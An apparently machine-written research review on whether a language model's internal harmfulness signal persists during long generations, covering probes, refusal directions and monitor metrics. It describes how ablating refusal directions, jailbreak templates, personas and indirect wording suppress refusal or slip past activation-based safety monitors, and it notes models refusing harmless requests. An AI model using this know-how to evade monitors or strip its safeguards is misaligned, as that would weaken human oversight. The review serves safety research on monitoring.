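# Does a language model's internal representation of harmful intent persist through a long generation, and how can that be measured?

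## What is measured when a harmfulness signal is said to persist

Large language models are programs that write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Companies that offer them as chat assistants train them to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with a poison or a phishing email. The model's internal computations differ between harmful and harmless requests even before it has written a word. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, used only 100 examples of each kind to fit a detector that told the two apart almost perfectly in 12 small models, including versions whose refusal behaviour other people had removed.

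Detectors of this sort usually take their reading at the end of the prompt. The model may then write hundreds or thousands of words, and it is less clear that the difference they detect lasts that long. This matters for stopping a harmful answer partway through, because a detector tuned on the prompt may no longer work by the time the answer turns dangerous.

"Harmful intent" here means the user's intent, as far as the model's internal representations reflect it, and not a motive of the model. A high score shows that the model has processed a harmful request, and a perfectly obedient or perfectly cautious model could produce the same score.

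### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

Each layer changes the vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), which is a small neural network, then works on that one token's vector alone. The layer adds both results to what was there before. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, write this for token $t$ at layer $l$ as

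$$h_t^{l} = h_t^{l-1} + \mathrm{Attn}^{l}(x_t) + \mathrm{MLP}^{l}(x_t).$$

A token's residual stream is the running sum of its initial vector and each layer's output, and its value at a given layer is the hidden state. Because layers only add to the sum, an early layer's contribution stays in it unless a later layer cancels it. The sum does not carry over from one token to the next. The sum for the 500th token starts from that token's own vector and can gain information about the user's request only through attention.

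A harmfulness signal can last through the layers at one token and still be absent from later tokens. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tracks a harmfulness score across layers at the last token of the prompt. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the score for harmful prompts stays near zero for roughly the first eight layers, rises through the middle ones and ends clearly positive. This shows how the model builds up the signal while processing one token, but not what happens to the signal once the model starts to write.

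Writing goes token by token. From the prompt $x$ and the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token and draws one:

$$y_t \sim p_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}).$$

A language model generates a token, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation, so its own output becomes part of the input for every later hidden state. Hidden states from the prompt depend only on text the model was given, while those from the answer depend increasingly on text it wrote. For this reason, *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) warns against treating hidden states from the answer as a simple extension of those from the prompt. The difference also appeared in measurements, where averages of hidden states over generated tokens had a regular structure that averages over prompt tokens lacked.

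A chat model receives the whole conversation as a single sequence of tokens, with special tokens to mark whose turn it is. The tokens that open the assistant's turn are called the assistant header. In Llama-3.1, the header consists of an end-of-turn marker, the word "assistant" between two role markers, and a blank line. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) defines generation depth as the number of tokens the assistant has produced since the prompt ended, so depth 0 comes directly after the prompt.

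Every measurement needs a readout position, the token whose hidden state the researcher takes, and small differences in position matter. Before the answer begins, two natural choices are the last token of the user's own words and the last token of the header. Zhao and colleagues found harmfulness more prominent at the first and refusal at the second. "The first token of the answer" is also ambiguous. *ForeSight* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) takes the hidden state after the model has processed the first token it generated. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (Weng, He and colleagues, 2026) measures one step earlier, at the position whose output predicts the first visible token of the answer.

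### Directions, probes and AUROC

The simplest way to find a harmfulness signal is to collect hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, at one layer and one readout position, and to subtract the average of one group from the average of the other:

$$v = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}.$$

The result is a harmfulness direction. The projection of a new hidden state $h$ onto it,

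$$s = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert},$$

is a single number that says how far $h$ extends along the direction. Llorente-Saguer scores prompts in this way. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* also divides by the length of $h$, which gives a cosine between −1 and 1. The choice can create an apparent decline. If hidden states grow longer in the course of an answer while their component along $v$ stays the same, the projection is constant and the cosine falls.

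A linear probe learns its direction from labelled examples instead of taking it from two averages. It computes

$$\hat{y} = \sigma(w^{\top} h + b),$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the offset $b$, and the function $\sigma$ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. A value above some threshold, usually 0.5, counts as harmful. Probes are cheap, because the model computes the hidden states anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, put the saving over a separate language model used as a monitor at about six orders of magnitude.

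Each hidden state belongs to one token, so scoring a whole passage requires pooling, a rule for combining many tokens into one number. McKenzie and colleagues compare several such rules, including the mean of the tokens' scores, their maximum, and the last token's score alone. These pooled scores are not part of the model itself. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that hidden states exist only for tokens, so the state of a reasoning step is always an aggregate of them.

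To judge a score, researchers mostly report the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the score ranks the groups the wrong way round, which is quite different from having no information. If the scores in both groups follow normal distributions, with means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ and standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_0$, there is a closed formula, given for medical tests in *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers*:

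$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_1-\mu_0}{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_0^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score or adding ten to all of them leaves it unchanged, although a detector with a fixed threshold would then behave very differently. AUROC can also hide differences that matter in use. Two of Llorente-Saguer's detectors had average AUROCs of 0.982 and 0.975, but with each set to falsely flag 1% of harmless prompts, the better one caught about 80% of the harmful prompts and the other 71%.

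### The request stays in the context

When the model generates its 500th token, the user's request is still in the context, and the model can attend to it. A harmfulness signal persists if the later hidden states also encode the request's harmful intent. Failing to find the signal there would not show that the model had lost access to the request. For example, a hidden state in the middle of a sentence about glassware might not encode the user's purpose, but the model might draw on the request again a few tokens later, when it becomes relevant.

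A single hidden state can retain the topic of a long text after losing much of its wording. *Rep2Text* (2025) describes an attempt to reconstruct Wikipedia passages from the hidden state of their last token at layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B. The share of recovered words, by a standard overlap score, fell from about 0.60 for passages of 8 tokens to 0.36 for passages of 64. On a smaller Llama model, the overlap was 0.46 at 16 tokens and 0.30 at both 128 and 256, while a score for the recovered topic stayed at 0.68 or higher. Harmfulness is presumably more like a topic than like wording, which gives some reason to expect it to last. But an encyclopedia passage keeps to one topic, so the result may not apply to an answer that opens with two pages of harmless background.

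Architecture also limits how far back a token can attend. Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, has five local attention layers for every global one. McKenzie and colleagues' compute estimates use a window of 1,024 tokens for each local layer in the 12B and 27B versions. (B stands for billions of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.) Once the answer is longer than that, only the global layers can attend to the request directly, and the local layers depend on information carried forward through the tokens in between. Their estimate for the Llama 3 models includes no such window. A harmfulness signal could therefore fade differently in the two families for reasons unrelated to safety training.

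What lies between the request and the readout position differs as well, and "long context" covers at least four situations.

The harmful part of a long prompt may be a small fraction of the text. McKenzie and colleagues tried a prompt that asks for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for instructions on harassing people in the street. Because the model has not yet written anything, any weakening of the harmfulness signal here comes from the harmless material around the request rather than from generation.

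When a model answers a single request with a long harmful text, each paragraph adds new harmful content, so a probe at token 1,000 may detect harmfulness from the most recent paragraph alone, even if no signal from the request has persisted. It also matters which model wrote the answer. Well-trained models rarely produce long harmful answers, so Zhang and colleagues had a deliberately misaligned model write them, then fed them to the tested models as if those models had written them. Replaying text this way gives every model the same words to process, but a tested model might never have generated those words itself.

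A long reasoning trace is text that the model generates to work out what to say before it gives its visible answer. It often includes discussion of the request, and it ends where the answer starts. Weng and colleagues take readings at six positions: the start of the assistant's turn, the start of the reasoning, three points within it, and the start of the answer.

In a long conversation, the user can change the request, and the exchange can draw the assistant into a role. Each new assistant turn also starts with a header, so the readout position closest to a decision recurs, unlike in a single long answer. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies long conversations, mostly with replayed scripts and mostly for factual truth, with a smaller test on ethics.

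A harmfulness signal that persists through one kind of generation may not persist through another. Throughout a reasoning trace, a probe is applied near text that discusses the request, which is not true of a long answer about kitchen equipment.

### Harmful request, harmful text, harmful outcome

A probe learns whatever its labels distinguish, and under the one word "harmfulness" researchers have used labels for different things.

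Zhao and colleagues label each request as harmful or harmless. The harmful requests come from published collections of dangerous instructions, and the harmless ones come mainly from a set of ordinary instructions. Each label is fixed before the model writes anything.

Zhang and colleagues study the harmfulness of the text written so far. They take harmful and benign answers, read hidden states at every 25th token up to the 500th, and train classifiers to recognise a harmful continuation in progress. Harmfulness in this sense can change from one sentence to the next.

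Wang and colleagues train a classifier to predict how a model's finished response will be judged, using the hidden state after the first generated token. To get the labels, they have three other language models judge each completed response and keep only the cases on which all three agree. They state explicitly that they are not trying to predict the harmfulness of the prompt.

The three labels often agree, and then nobody can tell which of them a probe has learned. They differ in ordinary cases. If a user asks for a phishing email and the model declines, the request is harmful, but the text is harmless at every token and so is the finished answer. If a jailbreak (a prompt built to get around the model's training) succeeds and the answer opens with a paragraph on the history of email fraud, then at token 50 the request is harmful, the text so far is harmless, and the finished answer will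 be harmful. An innocent question can also lead a model into dangerous detail that nobody asked for, in which case the request is harmless but the text so far and the finished answer are harmful.

The meaning of a change in a probe's score therefore depends on what the probe detects. If it detects whether the request was harmful, its score should stay constant, and a fall as the answer grows means that the representation has decayed or changed form. If it detects harm in the text so far, a rising score may only reflect the additional harmful text, so it is little evidence of memory. If it predicts whether the finished answer will be harmful, its score should drop within a few tokens of "I'm sorry, but", because a harmful answer has become less likely. Only the first probe measures whether a representation of the user's intent persists. The other two may be more useful for stopping a harmful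 answer, which is perhaps why so much of the evidence concerns them.

### Four senses of persistence

Even with the label settled, "the signal persists" can mean four things.

In the weakest sense, a harmfulness signal persists if *a refitted probe still succeeds*, meaning that a new linear probe trained at each token position can separate harmful from harmless cases. However, the probe at token 500 may rely on entirely different features from the probe at token 1.

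A stricter test is whether *a frozen probe still succeeds* when it is trained at one position and applied without retraining at others. Success indicates that the model encodes the difference in a similar way at both positions. A monitor with a single set of weights is used the same way in practice.

Neuroscientists have long used the same pair of tests, which they call temporal generalisation. They train a classifier on brain activity at one moment and test it at all the others. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* reports that classifiers fitted to each short window of recordings from the human temporal lobe could distinguish living and non-living things from about 100 milliseconds after the stimulus onwards. The paper separates this finding from the question of whether the underlying code stays the same, because the code can change while the information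 remains decodable. In the simulated deep network described in *Evidence for a deep, distributed and dynamic code for animacy*, classifiers fitted to early activity worked only at the moments right next to it.

*The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that a frozen classifier's failure indicates a changed format only if the noise is stable. If the hidden states become more scattered between token 1 and token 500, a frozen probe will do worse even if the format stays the same. Failure in both directions is more convincing evidence of a changed format: the early probe fails late and the late probe fails early, but each works well on the period it was trained on. A frozen probe's scores can also reverse. Lampinen and colleagues followed a fixed direction for factual truth through role-playing conversations and found that, for questions on the topic of the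 conversation, false answers came to score as more factual than true ones, while true answers to general science questions continued to score higher.

Another measure of persistence is whether *the projection keeps its size*. This is the easiest of the four to plot, but also the easiest to misread. It requires no classifier, only a plot of the average projection of harmful cases against token position, or better, of the gap between harmful and harmless cases.

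Finally, a study can measure whether *the signal still affects behaviour*. A probe shows that a researcher can extract the information, but not that later layers use it. The usual test is steering, which means adding the direction to the hidden states, or subtracting it, and checking whether the output changes. Zhao and colleagues add their harmfulness direction at every token of a harmless instruction and count how often the model then refuses. A test of persistence would have to do the same deep inside an answer. The effect there could differ in kind as well as in strength, because Lampinen and colleagues found that the same intervention can push behaviour in opposite directions at different points in a conversation. Weng and colleagues instead measure how far each attention or MLP step shifts the model's next-token preferences from words of compliance towards words of refusal. They measure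 this separately from how well a probe can read harmfulness at the same place.

### An example in which the measures disagree

The measures can contradict one another on the same data. In a hypothetical example, a harmfulness direction is fitted at the first token of the answer, where projections average 4 for harmful cases and 0 for harmless ones. Both groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, and they are equally common. A threshold of 2, halfway between the averages, is used to classify cases. At token 500, the harmful average has dropped to 2 and the harmless average is still 0, but the standard deviation has fallen to 0.8.

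| | Token 1 | Token 500 |
|---|---|---|
| Average projection, harmful | 4 | 2 |
| Average projection, harmless | 0 | 0 |
| Standard deviation in each group | 2 | 0.8 |
| Accuracy with the threshold fixed at 2 | 84% | 75% |
| Accuracy with the threshold halfway between the averages | 84% | 89% |
| AUROC | 0.92 | 0.96 |

The projection has halved, and a chart of it would look like plain decay. Accuracy at the old threshold also suggests decay. At token 1, the threshold lies one standard deviation from each group's average, so it classifies $\Phi(1)$, or 84%, of each group correctly. At token 500, it lies exactly on the harmful average, so it misses half of the harmful cases but correctly classifies over 99% of the harmless ones, for a mean accuracy of about 75%.

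Yet the groups are easier to tell apart at token 500 than at token 1. The formula gives an AUROC of $\Phi(4/\sqrt{8})$, about 0.92, at token 1 and $\Phi(2/\sqrt{1.28})$, about 0.96, at token 500. AUROC rose because the gap between the averages halved while the spread within each group shrank by more than half. The direction still separates the groups, and moving the threshold to 1 raises accuracy to 89%.

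The contrast is larger for a monitor with a strict limit on false alarms. At token 1, a threshold of about 4.65 flags only 1% of harmless cases and catches 37% of harmful ones. At token 500, the same threshold catches less than 0.1% of harmful cases, whereas one reset to flag 1% of harmless cases at that position would catch 57%.

The projection can also halve because the direction separating the groups turns. Suppose that at token 500 the gap between the groups is still 4, with a standard deviation of 2 in every direction, but the gap's direction has turned by 60 degrees. Since the cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, the gap along the old direction is only 2, but the standard deviation is still 2. The frozen direction's AUROC falls to $\Phi(2/\sqrt{8})$, about 0.76, while a refitted probe still reaches 0.92. After a 90-degree turn, the frozen direction would perform at chance and the refitted probe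 would still reach 0.92.

The 60-degree turn and the case in the table give the same average projections, 4 at the start and 2 at token 500. A new threshold repairs the detector in the table's case, but after the turn it needs a new direction. Neither calculation shows whether the signal still influences what the model writes, because that depends on which direction the later layers respond to.

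## Harmfulness and refusal are separate signals at the end of the prompt

A well-trained model refuses nearly all harmful requests and answers nearly all harmless ones, so a direction that separates the two groups at the end of the prompt may track either the harm in the request or the upcoming refusal. The difference matters for persistence because a refusal takes only a sentence or two, while the request remains harmful however long the answer is.

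### From one refusal direction to several

Arditi and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a direction by subtracting the mean hidden state for harmless instructions from the mean for harmful ones, at the special tokens that follow the instruction. Removing this direction from the hidden states (ablation) made the models answer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Other researchers then used this refusal direction to detect harmful requests, and Zhao and colleagues point out that they often assumed it encoded harmfulness.

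Later work confirmed the effect but not that a single direction accounts for it. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found cones of directions that can all control refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two clusters, one for safety and content policy and one for requests that are underspecified or beyond the model's capabilities. Steering harder along any of these directions increased refusals of both harmful and benign prompts.

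A direction of this kind can also change the wording of a refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) tested Gemma-2-9B on questions about itself that the model already refuses, such as what its system prompt is. When the difference between harmful and normal prompts was added, the model still refused, but its use of words about content safety rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. With random directions, the rate stayed between 1.13 and 2.16.

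### Two readout positions

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt in Llama 2 Chat 7B, Llama 3 Instruct 8B and Qwen2 Instruct 7B. The prompt ends with the assistant header in Llama 3 and with a short closing marker in Llama 2. Both positions can attend to the entire request, and only special tokens lie between them.

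When Zhao and colleagues deleted those few tokens, the refusal rate on a standard set of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2, from 96.0% to 58.9% in Llama 3, and from 98.0% to 81.3% in Qwen2.

They then built two reference groups, harmful requests that the model refused and harmless requests that it accepted, and averaged the hidden states in each. For a new hidden state $h$ they computed

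$$s = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}}),$$

which is positive when $h$ lies closer to the refused harmful group. The informative cases are those in which harmfulness and refusal come apart. Some harmful requests get an answer, and some harmless ones get a refusal, such as a question about an options-trading strategy called a strangle. On average, these cases changed sides between the two positions:

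| | Nearer group at the last instruction token | Nearer group at the last prompt token |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request, refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

Requests group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by whether the model will refuse at the last prompt token. The grouping by refusal appears in early layers in Llama 3 and Qwen2, but only in later layers in Llama 2. Zhao and colleagues also tested the tokens between these two positions and two tokens before the end of the instruction. Both kinds of exception grouped by harmfulness in all three models only at the last instruction token.

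The choice of examples could explain part of this. The refused harmless requests all come from one test set, XSTest, which also supplied some of the accepted harmless requests, so they might group together because they share a style. But style cannot explain why the same requests switch groups a few tokens later. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) raises a more serious doubt. In that paper, wrongly refused harmless requests overlapped with requests the model answered when projected onto a refusal direction at layer 11. The grouping by refusal may therefore depend on the model or the kind of task.

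### Steering with each direction

Zhao and colleagues fitted a harmfulness direction at the last instruction token. They also used refused and accepted requests to fit a refusal direction at the last prompt token. In Llama 3, adding the harmfulness direction to harmless instructions raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, at layer 9. Adding the refusal direction raised it to as much as 100%, at layer 11.

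The harmfulness direction was much weaker in the other two models, Llama 2 and Qwen2, where it produced far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. It worked best at layer 9 in Llama 2 and around layer 13 in Qwen2. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model uses the harmfulness signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that the signal is not always enough to cause a refusal. If so, a strong harmfulness signal late in an answer would not guarantee that the model stops.

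The harmfulness direction also varies with the type of harm. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the harmfulness directions for other categories, while the refusal direction for the same category averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions. A single harmfulness direction therefore averages several different ones, so a low projection may mean only that the request belongs to a category the average represents poorly.

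### The reply-inversion task

Both directions can cause refusals, so counting refusals cannot show what each one encodes. Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a task in which a harmful request calls for an affirmative answer. They added a question after the request, such as whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

Without steering, the expected answer for a harmless request is "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". For harmful requests, the expected answer is "Certainly". Subtracting the harmfulness direction changed it to "No", but subtracting the refusal direction did not. The pattern held in Qwen2 and Llama 3, though Llama 3 required a differently worded question because smaller models sometimes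 responded to the original request instead of the question.

The harmless case is weak evidence about the refusal direction, because the answer was already "No" and would have stayed "No" even if the direction had no effect. In a more informative example from Zhao and colleagues' conference slides, adding the refusal direction to a dangerous request changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". If the direction had made the request seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed "Certainly".

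The size of the effect depended on which category the harmfulness direction came from. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen2 on harmful requests about hate, harassment and violence, subtracting a different direction each time. The matching direction and the one for adult content each turned 100% of the answers into "No". The direction for political campaigning did so for only 32%, and the average over all categories for 52%.

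In an online discussion of the work, a reader asked what "refusal" meant in the inversion task, where it is measured by the word "No" rather than by the stock phrases of apology or inability used elsewhere in the study. The reader objected that saying "No" answers the question, whereas truly refusing means declining to answer it, and that the result therefore undermines the claim that the refusal direction controls refusal. The researchers confirmed that the plotted rate was the rate of "No". They said that "refusal direction" was mainly a functional name, and that the direction might work shallowly, by eliciting words that mean refusal. They expected that, without the instruction to choose between two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes say something like "No".

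The objection limits what we can infer from the refusal direction, but it is weaker against the harmfulness direction, because that direction changed the model's answer to a question about harm. In a study of persistence, a refusal signal may therefore reflect the next few words more than a lasting decision.

### Disguised requests and fine-tuning

Zhao and colleagues next looked at three types of successful jailbreak: adding a string of optimised tokens, inserting the request into an elaborate template, and rewording it persuasively. Added strings and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, but the harmfulness score sometimes remained high. Persuasive rewording sometimes pushed the harmfulness score below zero.

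In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar split at layer 27 of Llama-3.1-8B. Asking the model to play a persona suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal, rewording the request did the reverse, and hiding it in computer code suppressed both. Successful jailbreaks therefore do not all affect these signals in the same way. Which jailbreaks succeed may also vary between models trained with the same recipe. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared 150 models with one billion parameters each. The success rates of individual jailbreak prompts correlated at 0.984 between copies from the same pretraining run, but at only 0.811 between runs that used the same data with a different random seed.

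Fine-tuning, or further training on a small set of examples, separates the two signals more cleanly because the wording of the request stays fixed. Zhao and colleagues trained models on 50 to 400 harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The models began to accept new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score at the last instruction token hardly changed.

Traces of refusal also survived. At the last prompt token, the researchers compared harmless requests with harmful ones that the model now accepted. Adding the direction that separated the two groups to harmless instructions still caused refusals, although the effect weakened slightly with more training examples. This fits poorly with the idea that the last prompt token encodes only what the model will do, since the model now accepted both groups.

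### Latent Guard

Zhao and colleagues turned the harmfulness score into a detector, Latent Guard. It averages $s$ over all layers at the last instruction token, using reference means from 100 harmful and 100 harmless examples, and flags a request if the average is positive. They compared it with Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model that Meta trained to classify unsafe text. The table gives the percentage of correct classifications, with Llama Guard's result in parentheses.

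| Test cases | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks with an added string | 100.0 (100.0) | 91.0 (99.2) | 100.0 (97.8) |
| Jailbreaks by persuasion | 41.6 (0.0) | 65.0 (6.8) | 75.0 (17.8) |
| Jailbreaks with a template | 100.0 (76.0) | 100.0 (50.0) | 53.5 (91.4) |
| Harmless requests, refused | 100.0 (84.4) | 78.5 (50.0) | 91.6 (50.0) |
| Harmful requests, accepted | 93.9 (45.5) | 59.3 (37.3) | 54.6 (59.4) |

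Each row contains only harmful or only harmless cases, so a detector that flagged everything would score 100% on four of the five rows. The Llama 2 version tended to flag too much on ToxicChat, a collection of conversations between users and chatbots, where it caught 72.7% of unsafe items but passed only 35.3% of safe ones. The other two versions passed over 80% of safe items but caught only about a third of unsafe ones, while Llama Guard caught 47.2%.

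Latent Guard also did badly on categories missing from its reference examples. On a test set from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version caught 21.5% of sexual content. Adding a few dozen examples of that category raised the figure to 94.1%. Both figures cover only unsafe text, so some of the gain could come from flagging more text of every kind, including safe text.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, ran a harder test of the harmfulness score on a larger model, Gemma 4 31B. A language model phrased 647 harmful requests at three levels of directness while keeping their intent the same. Gemma answered 12 of them in their most direct form and 340 in their most indirect form. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, a rebuilt Latent Guard caught 66% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused but only 24% of those Gemma answered.

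Gemma refused 284 requests when they were worded plainly but answered them when they were worded indirectly. The indirect wording lowered their projection on the harmfulness direction by 2.35 standard deviations of the scores for ordinary prompts, and their projection on the refusal direction by 4.95. Since the intent was the same in both versions, the harmfulness direction must partly track how openly a request states its aim.

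Karne found the same dependence on wording inside Qwen3Guard, a separate safety classifier. Qwen3Guard flagged 26% of the indirect requests that Gemma had answered. It flagged 96% after Karne added the average difference between blunt and indirect versions of *harmless* requests to its internal representations. In a long answer, mild or technical wording might similarly lower a harmfulness score without the model losing any information about the request.

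### Two concepts or two readings of one

The inversion task shows that the two directions have different effects, but this does not prove that they represent independent concepts. A model might form a single estimate of harm while processing the instruction, then convert it into a preference for refusal words at the special tokens. A direction fitted before the conversion would change the answer to a question about harm, and one fitted after it would mainly change the words, even though both derive from the same estimate.

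There is some evidence for such a sequence. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, swapped parts of the hidden states between 42 matched pairs of requests in OLMo-3-7B, an open model. Swapping a single harm direction affected refusal, and swapping broader moral content as well added little, which suggests that harm is an input to the refusal decision. In Llama-3.1-8B, the broader content also affected refusal.

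But models also refuse some harmless requests, which a simple conversion of harmfulness into refusal cannot explain. These requests have low harmfulness scores and high refusal scores, so something else must also contribute to refusal, perhaps alarming words or the chat format. The two signals can therefore vary separately, even if harmfulness normally drives refusal.

The inversion task also has a flaw. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to the instruction tokens, which come before the question, but they added the refusal direction to every token of the prompt because it had almost no effect on the instruction alone. The main comparison therefore varies both the direction and where it is added. Comparing the two directions at the instruction tokens, where only the harmfulness direction changes the answer, removes that problem. But the refusal direction may fail there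 because it was fitted at the special tokens and is in the wrong format for earlier ones.

Zhao and colleagues also cite the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions, whose average cosine in Llama 2 is about 0.1. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because directions taken from the two kinds of token position tend to be nearly perpendicular anyway. Reblitz-Richardson found that hidden states at the token where the chat format switches to the assistant's turn vary along only 8 to 15 effective dimensions, far fewer than at tokens of ordinary content. A small cosine also doesn't establish that there is a working refusal mechanism. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a refusal direction with a cosine of 0.06 to harm that predicted decisions only weakly and restored almost no refusals.

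The angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions also depends on the layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chua and colleagues found them closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular at layer 27. Zhao and colleagues got their strongest steering results in the closely related Llama 3 at layers 9 and 11, near the depth where the two directions may largely coincide. They describe their study as an existence proof, limited to models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. It supports the existence of two separable signals but doesn't show that each of the two tokens carries only one of them.

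### What a fading refusal signal means

Because harmfulness and refusal are separable signals, a decline in the refusal signal does not by itself show that the harmfulness signal has declined. After a successful jailbreak, the refusal score can be low at the last prompt token even though the harmfulness score was high at the last instruction token. The refusal signal may also fade once the model has started to comply, and in a model that reasons first, it may shift before the answer begins. To track harmfulness through an answer, researchers need a direction they have checked against harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. Even then, the result will depend on the token from which they extract the direction.

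Zhao and colleagues measured both signals before the model began its answer, so their results cannot show how long either one lasts. Chua and colleagues averaged hidden states over the first 32 tokens of the answer. For jailbreaks that used a persona or rewording, the harmfulness signal was strong in those tokens, even where it had been weak in the prompt. At layer 27, the harmfulness direction from the prompt was still aligned with the one from the answer. But they fitted the answer's direction by contrasting harmful answers with benign ones, so the signal may come from the harmful text the model had just written rather than from the request.

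## A classifier trained on the first token and applied to later ones in Llama and Qwen

ForeSight is a classifier that forecasts from the first generated token whether the finished answer will be judged harmful. In September 2026, Wang and colleagues ran a frozen-probe test of it on two models from different families, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3-8B. They trained the classifier at the first token and applied it unchanged at other positions.

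The classifier remained predictive at later positions in both models, though its accuracy declined over the course of the answer in Qwen and was more stable in Llama. Accuracy was also lower one step before the first token, when the model had read the prompt but written nothing. Wang and colleagues describe these accuracy curves only qualitatively, and conclude that first-token safety signals persist but may weaken during generation.

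### What the classifier predicts

ForeSight fits a sparse linear classifier at each layer, keeps the most informative components of the hidden states, and compresses them by clustering, which leaves 648 numbers for Llama. The persistence test uses the selection and weights from the first token unchanged.

The training questions come from HarmEval, a collection of about 550 questions in 11 prohibited categories. Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2024) built it in *SafeInfer* by asking GPT-4 whether each question was harmful and keeping those with a toxicity score of at least 0.7. Wang and colleagues had each tested model answer the questions. The three judging models did not see the questions, and their verdict had to be unanimous.

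Every request in HarmEval is therefore harmful, so a perfect detector of harmful intent would give them all the same high score. Even a steep decline in the forecast would not show that the model's representation of the user's intent had faded. The request may still influence the score, though. Wang and colleagues describe some false alarms in which a sensitive question received a safe or evasive answer, and they suggest that early hidden states sometimes overemphasise the risk in the question.

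Much of the forecast could come from the first word. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, collected answers from the same two models to open questions about hazardous biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Llama began 99.5% of its refusals with "I", but 1.7% of its other answers. Qwen began 94.4% of its refusals with "I" or "As", and 0.8% of the rest. The hidden state at one of these words therefore contains a strong clue about whether the model is refusing.

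This would explain why accuracy is lower one step earlier, before the model has generated a word. Wang and colleagues also attribute the difference to additional information at the first generated token. But a classifier refitted at the end of the prompt might be just as accurate.

Wang and colleagues argue that the hidden states contain more information than the opening words do, because text-based detectors performed poorly on short openings. But those detectors were a weak comparison. The language models among them had instructions to choose "harmless" when an opening was too short or ambiguous. A text classifier trained on the same labels scored 49.84 on the paper's F1 measure whether it used a quarter of the training data or all of it, so it had apparently learned very little.

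### One harmful answer in the Qwen test set

Qwen rarely gave a harmful answer to these questions. On HarmEval, the three judges agreed that 458 of its answers were harmless and 9 were harmful. For Llama, they agreed that 269 were harmless and 159 were harmful.

The main results show how few harmful answers reached the Qwen test set. One of the methods compared with ForeSight has an accuracy of 98.94% and an F1 of 49.73. F1 combines two kinds of error for a given class:

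$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN},$$

where $TP$ counts the members of the class that the classifier found, $FN$ those it missed, and $FP$ the cases it wrongly assigned to the class. Averaging the F1 of both classes gives the macro F1.

The published accuracy and average F1 are what the method would score if the test set had 94 answers, one of them harmful, and it labeled them all harmless. It would get 93 of 94 right, or 98.94%. Its F1 would be $186/187 = 0.9947$ for the harmless class and zero for the harmful class, for an average of 0.4973.

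They would also match a test set with no harmful answers and a single false alarm. ForeSight's own F1 of 83.06 on the same data rules this out, because the macro F1 could not exceed 50 under this convention if there were no harmful answers. If one of the 94 answers is harmful, a classifier that catches it and raises one false alarm has F1 scores of $2/3$ and $184/185$, which average 0.8306.

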